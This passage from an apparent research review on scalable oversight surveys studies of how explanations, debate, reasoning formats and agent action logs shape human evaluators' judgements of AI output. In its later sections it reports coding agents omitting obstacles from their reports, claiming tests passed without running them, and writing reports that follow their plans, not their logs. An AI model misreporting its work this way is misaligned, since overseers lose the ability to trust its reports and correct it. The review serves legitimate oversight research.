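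Participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, so the study did not measure how well they judged the claims. In pilot sessions, the researchers had asked whether each claim was true or false, and people had often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI. The pilot design may have been better for an overseer who wants a sound judgement of the claim.

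The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so participants also looked for other clues about how reliable the documents were. Some treated statistics as a sign of credibility, although numbers alone don't show that a source is reliable. An overseer who hides sources to avoid bias may therefore lead evaluators to rely on worse clues.

### What an explanation could be worth

An explanation may fail to improve a decision because it was badly written or because there was nothing for it to add. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) separate these possibilities by treating an explanation as information for a specific decision. They calculate how well an ideal reader could decide with different kinds of information, then compare this with how well people do.

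Their first result, an application of Blackwell's ordering, is that an ideal reader who has the whole case and the AI's prediction gains nothing from an explanation that the AI computed from them. Expecting an explanation to help therefore means assuming that people miss some of the information in the case itself. That is usually a safe assumption, but the benefit depends on what they miss.

The method calculates three quantities:

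1. The theoretic value is the gap between an ideal reader who has the whole case and one who knows only how common each answer is. It sets a limit on what better use of the case could achieve.
2. The human-complementary value is the part of this gap that remains after an ideal reader has made the best use of people's own unaided decisions.
3. The behavioural value is how much better people decide with the explanation than without it, measured in an experiment.

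In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 programs are good. An ideal reader who knows only this rejects them all and judges 70 correctly. If the full record shows whether each program is good, an ideal reader of the record judges all 100 correctly, so the theoretic value is 30 points. Suppose unaided evaluators approve 80% of the good programs and 40% of the faulty ones, and so judge 66 correctly. Only 24 of the 52 programs they approve are good, so an ideal reader who sees only their verdicts would still reject every program. The human-complementary value is therefore also 30 points.

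If an explanation raises the evaluators' score from 66 to 81, its behavioural value is 15 points. But evaluators could have gained 4 of those points by learning that most programs are faulty and rejecting them all. Guo, Ustun and Hullman consider an experiment poorly designed if people do worse than this policy, because an explanation can then look useful merely by correcting a mistake about how common each answer is.

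The method was applied to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Unaided, they captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left plenty of room for explanations to help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the content of the explanations, such as closer reading or greater trust in the AI.

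The other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used beer and book reviews. People were already good at this task, and most of the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what their own decisions already reflected. The behavioural values were correspondingly small, from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. An overseer could have predicted this from a pilot study without explanations and saved the cost of the main experiment.

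Guo, Ustun and Hullman also tried a task closer to AI oversight, deciding whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations listed features of the model's internal activity, and a separate language model simulated the human decision-makers. Three features gave an ideal reader nearly all the useful information, but the simulated decision-makers kept improving up to five, where the gain was 4 points. Because no people were tested, the result shows how to use the method but is only weak evidence of how human auditors would do.

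All of Jain and colleagues' raters could search the web, so with enough effort an unaided rater could have found the quotations that helped those who saw them. Raters who saw the quotations spent much longer on each sentence than unaided raters did, so the quotations didn't save time. They may have helped by showing raters passages they would otherwise have missed. That would also explain why the quotations stopped helping once raters were better at the task and could find such passages themselves.

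### Checking a display without an answer key

All these measures of accuracy need a correct answer for each case. Bansal and colleagues removed reviews whose sentiment was unclear, because they couldn't have scored decisions about those reviews. Guo, Ustun and Hullman require a true state of the world and labelled data. An overseer who wants to learn how much an evaluator minds a deleted file has no correct answer to use as a label.

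Jain and colleagues suggest that people are by definition more accurate than an AI about human preferences. That may be right about whose preferences count, but a particular judgement can still misreport those preferences. If an evaluator approves a program because the AI recommended it, the approval reflects their trust in the AI much more than what they value in programs. The overseer needs another way to check whether a display produces judgements that reflect the evaluator's values.

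Part of the evaluators' judgement can be checked against the record. Before asking them which of two runs is better, the overseer can ask whether either run deleted a file. If they get this wrong, their preference between the runs can't safely be read as a view about deletions. A display that leads to correct answers has passed a necessary test, but evaluators may still be copying the AI's opinion of how much the deletion matters.

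The overseer can also create an answer key by telling evaluators what to value, as Tung and colleagues did in their study of robot routes. To compare displays, the overseer could tell evaluators that a deletion is as bad as a given loss of speed, then see which display leads to the most accurate estimate of that trade-off. This tests whether people can use the display to apply a value they were given, but not whether the display would influence them while they were working out their own.

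To test real values, the overseer can set aside some of an evaluator's choices, infer the values from the rest, and see how well they predict the choices set aside. Those choices should come from better conditions, with thorough evidence, enough time and no verdict on the screen. Otherwise, a model can score well without representing the evaluators' values. If evaluators who see the AI's verdict follow it 90% of the time, a model that repeats the verdict will predict 90% of their choices on that display. If they agree with the AI only 60% of the time in the better conditions, the same model's score will fall to 60%.

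Even a perfect model of someone's values wouldn't predict every choice, because people aren't fully consistent. If evaluators give the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, and every choice is equally noisy, the highest possible accuracy is about 89%. An overseer needs to measure this consistency before judging an accuracy of 85% to be poor.

Another check is whether two displays imply the same values. Suppose run A is faster than run B, which is worth 2 units to the evaluator, but run A deleted a file, which costs w. If the evaluator thinks the deletion has probability q, the standard choice formula gives

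log-odds of choosing A = 2 − q × w

If evaluators see a clear note about the deletion, q is 1. If they then choose A 12% of the time, the log-odds are about −2, so w is 4. If they instead see a summary that only hints at the deletion, they choose A half the time. An overseer who assumes that the hint was as clear as the note will conclude that w is 2. Evaluators can't value the same file at both 4 and 2, so the overseer can tell there is an error without knowing the true value of w.

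The mismatch doesn't show which display is at fault. The estimates would agree if evaluators who read the summary thought a deletion only 50% likely, and the overseer can ask them whether they did. If they were certain of it, the note may have made the deletion seem more important to them than it otherwise would. They may also have no settled view about deletions, in which case neither estimate is right.

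Agreement between displays is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both displays can have the same fault. If evaluators shown either display think deletions are half as likely as the overseer assumes, both estimates of w will be half the true value and will match. The same could happen if one AI wrote both the note and the summary and played down the deletion in each. The check works best with displays that have little in common, such as the results of a test that the overseer ran and an excerpt from the raw log. None of the experiments above compared displays in this way. With assigned values, the overseer could also measure how often two displays lead to the same wrong answer.

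## Arguments, reasoning traces and action logs as evidence

An evaluator who reads an AI's reasoning and verdict sees only the case for one answer. The overseer could add an argument for the other answer, lay out the steps that led to the AI's answer, or show a record of what the AI did. Researchers have tried all three on people, but some report how often people judged correctly, some how confident they were, and some which display they liked. A display that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

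### Arguments for both answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people online for the first of two experiments in *Confirmation bias*. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They first guessed an answer and gave it a probability. They then questioned GPT-3.5, a 2023 model that they knew was right most of the time, and gave a final probability. When asked directly, the model got exactly three of each person's four questions right. Half the participants also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, before the conversation.

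| | No arguments | Arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy (the model alone: 75%) | 69% | 73% |
| Average increase in the odds given to the model's answer | 5 times | 3 times |
| Error of the final probabilities (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. They made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison and each person had only one such question. Across both groups, people answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly (38%), compared with about 82% of the questions the model got right.

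Even some of those 72 successes may not reflect good judgement. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 argued for the correct answer during the conversation, so the person may simply have followed it. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what they got it to say. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model whose lies are consistent.

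People who had read the arguments gave worse probabilities because they were warier of a model that was usually right. If the model had been right only half the time, their probabilities would probably have been better than the other group's. Whether this wariness helps therefore depends on how reliable the AI is, which evaluators may not know.

### Research that raises confidence in wrong answers

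In the second experiment, people had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received six AI-written questions to guide their research.

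Accuracy was 74% without the guiding questions and 73% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Anyone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75% without doing any research. Ten other people who had only web search averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held anyone back, but research skill clearly varied a lot.

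Experts reviewed the guiding questions for the twelve cases GPT-4 got wrong and thought that only 39% of the questions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing that specifically contradicted it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports what they already believe.

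If people interpret the evidence correctly, research should always lower their average confidence in wrong answers, even though it can reasonably raise their confidence in most of them. Suppose research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. An evaluator who starts at 75% confidence should go up to 80% after finding no contradiction, which will happen with most wrong answers, and drop to 33% after finding one. Average confidence in wrong answers then falls to 66%. The rise in the experiment therefore suggests that people misread what they found, unless online sources happened to be misleading on those twelve questions.

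An overseer can't treat an evaluator's confidence as a sign of a careful check, even when the evaluator has spent 20 minutes checking. Researchers could test whether it helps to have evaluators do their research before they see the AI's answer.

### A more hopeful result re-examined

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in the shorter version of *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found a simpler explanation for the result on one of the two tasks, a set of factual exam questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. This suggests that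 they answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, without checking those answers or telling a good argument from a bad one. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55. The model gets 70 right, spread evenly over the questions. If the person accepts the model's answers to the 60 questions they don't know, the pair gets 40 + 42 = 82 right. The advantage over the model disappears once a newer model knows everything the person knows.

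The transcripts are only weak evidence that people used this strategy, because people may also send more messages when a question is hard. The strategy also does not explain the results of the other task, which was about stories too long to read in the time allowed. In that task, accuracy was unrelated to the number of messages, and people had little knowledge of their own to draw on.

### Debate

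In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an opponent can expose them. In 2023 Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories the judges couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who heard no arguments.

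A lone expert who lies half the time is an easier baseline for debate to beat than an AI that argues for its own answer. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with the harder baseline, using weak language models as judges. They found no consistent overall advantage for debate, although it helped when the AI was wrong. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment found the same pattern when people judged two-sided arguments. They knew of no published test in which human judges did better with debate or a similar method than with a frontier model arguing for its own answer. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, the debate display had the lowest accuracy.

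Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judges' accuracy is the wrong measure if the aim is to train an honest AI. Suppose judges believe everything an AI tells them. If the AI is honest 90% of the time, they will be right 90% of the time, but training the AI on their approval would give it no reason to stay honest. The paper proposes a different measure, the agent score difference:

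log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the AI has argued for that instead. A judge who believes everything gives 1 in both cases, so the difference log p(true) − log p(false) is 0. If the judge gives 0.8 when the AI argues for the true answer and 0.6 when it argues for the false one, the difference is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29, and the AI does slightly better by being honest.

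The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. They do add up to 1 in a debate between equally skilled AIs that speak at the same time, because the judge sees the same exchange whichever side an AI takes. If the judge in such a debate gives the true answer a probability of 0.8, the false answer gets 0.2, and the difference between their natural logs is 1.39.

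Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this measure on 100 school maths problems, with a small language model as the judge. Debate gave honesty the largest advantage. A judge that could question a single AI did worse on this measure than a judge with no AI input, apparently because the conversation gave the AI more chances to mislead. More persuasive debaters also gave honesty a larger advantage, which is encouraging for using debate with stronger systems. But the results may not carry over to human evaluators judging a system that has learned to deceive them, because no people took part and the AIs lied only because the researchers told them to.

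Like accuracy, the measure requires cases with known answers. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on how often today's AI happens to lie.

### Six ways to lay out reasoning

An AI can show the steps that led to its answer instead of arguing for it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compares six formats for showing these steps, using 50 people recruited through university classes. The researchers chose 27 arithmetic, factual and logic problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then planted one error in each of 42 traces.

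| Format | Preferred by | False alarms on sound reasoning | Planted errors located | Willingness to rely on it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
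| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and decompositions but are better at finding errors in plain steps. The evidence against plans is strong, since people located only 57% of the errors in them. The evidence against decompositions is weaker, because people located errors in a series of subproblems almost as often as in plain steps, and the difference in false alarms was only a handful of answers. Only slightly more people preferred plans (13) than plain steps (11).

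The researchers also did not test all the formats in exactly the same way. For the factual questions, they could plant errors only in the subproblem and template formats.

When asked which format best supported critical evaluation, more people chose the subproblems than any other format, although it had the most false alarms. An overseer who wants accurate judgements should therefore test displays on cases with known errors instead of asking evaluators which they find most useful. Evaluators' willingness to rely on a format measures their trust, and high trust is good only if the reasoning is sound.

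These traces had about four steps and a visible error. An agent's record can run to hundreds of steps, and the problem may be an omission. Lim and colleagues also note that a model's written reasoning can differ from what determined its answer, so a trace with no visible error is limited evidence of how the model reached that answer.

### Full and condensed records of an agent's actions

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that browses the web for them. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

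In the first study, participants had the ordinary record, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, the participant believed a record that listed three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart held only two.

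The second study tested three condensed displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The full record was always available. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little besides the process.

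Participants' preferences again differed from their views on what would help them check. On average, participants ranked the full record last for overall preference, but those who also ranked the displays by how useful they were for checking put it first.

In the third study, the researchers compared the full record alone with the full record plus the checklist, whose items were each linked to the relevant steps.

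| | Full record | Full record with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers people caught, but their averages imply that people caught no more errors with the checklist than without it. The small gain in accuracy came from people marking two fewer correct answers as wrong. People did catch errors faster with the checklist, in 230 seconds instead of 271.

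The effect on confidence matters more to an overseer. With the full record alone, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so an overseer could have sent the low-confidence cases for a second check. This difference disappeared with the checklist. The finding is based on only 11 missed errors in each condition, and the estimated increase in confidence ranges from almost nothing to very large, so a bigger study is needed.

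A likely cause is that the checklist repeated the agent's own account. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on what the agent had said, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. An overseer could avoid this by ticking a requirement only when evidence other than the agent's word confirms that it was met.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also found misplaced confidence, among 36 people doing programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective without producing an error message. Participants were often highly confident while missing these silent defects. Some ran only generic checks that didn't expose the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. A longer record probably wouldn't help the second group, but a test result that states what failed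 might.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) concludes that people need to take part in an agent's decisions as it works, rather than review the work better afterwards. In its main study, 16 people used both an ordinary agent and one that let them inspect and change each step. Taking part affected the results and how well people understood the task. This is a good reason to let people intervene, but a comparison with an ordinary agent can't rule out that a better review display would also have worked. People's corrections may also reveal what they value, but the finished work is then partly their own, so their approval of it is weaker evidence about the agent.

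### Summaries written by the agent

Developers who give a task to a coding agent often begin their review by reading the agent's own summary. The agent then selects the evidence people use to judge it, so training it for their approval can reward leaving out bad news.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses these omissions under "Blocker Deception". OpenAI says that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce them. The tests did not measure how people responded to the models' reports.

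A report that mentions no obstacles isn't necessarily bad news, because most runs may not have met any. Suppose 20% of runs meet an obstacle, and the agent mentions it in 70% of those cases. Then about 7% of the reports that mention no obstacle come from runs that met one. If a new version of the agent mentions only half, the figure rises to about 11%. Evaluators who are used to the old version will then trust these reports too much, and they won't be able to tell from the reports alone.

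An overseer who uses the verdicts to learn values also has to keep a copy of the summary each evaluator read. Otherwise, if an evaluator approves without knowing that a file is missing, the overseer could wrongly conclude that the evaluator doesn't care about that.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with logs of what the agents did. Across 5,115 real sessions, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions on average. The figure is low mostly because the reports were short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so even an honest report with four claims about 59 actions could not have scored above 7%.

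Their hand check of 99 individual claims is more worrying, because the log supported only 36. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had run none. Simple matching rules couldn't settle these 99 claims, so the supported share may be much higher in reports generally. But an AI checker accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims, so an overseer can't rely on such a checker without testing it first.

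The reports were also least faithful when the work had not gone to plan. When agents followed their stated plans, the sequence of actions in the report tended to match the log. The further agents departed from their plans, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the log. Omissions were a weak warning sign, since reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that these findings do not show that the agents intended to deceive.

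They suggest linking each claimed outcome to the action that verified it, and marking claims that have no such action. If an agent wrote "All tests pass" without running any tests, a note beside the claim would say so. The software around the agent records the log, so the agent can't leave an action out of it. But the agent can choose commands that hide errors, as in the CUDA example. The study had no human readers, so whether such notes would improve people's judgements remains to be tested.

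An overseer could run that test by adapting the agent score difference. The overseer would take runs in which the agent hit an obstacle, write one report of each that mentions the obstacle and one that omits it, and show the two versions to different evaluators. Suppose they approve 50% of the honest reports and 90% of the incomplete ones. The difference is log(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, so training on these approvals would reward the omission. If adding the notes from the log cuts approval of the incomplete reports to 30%, the difference becomes log(0.5/0.3), or +0.51, and training would reward honesty instead. The overseer would still need to watch for overjustification, since an agent might start running tests only to have something to show.
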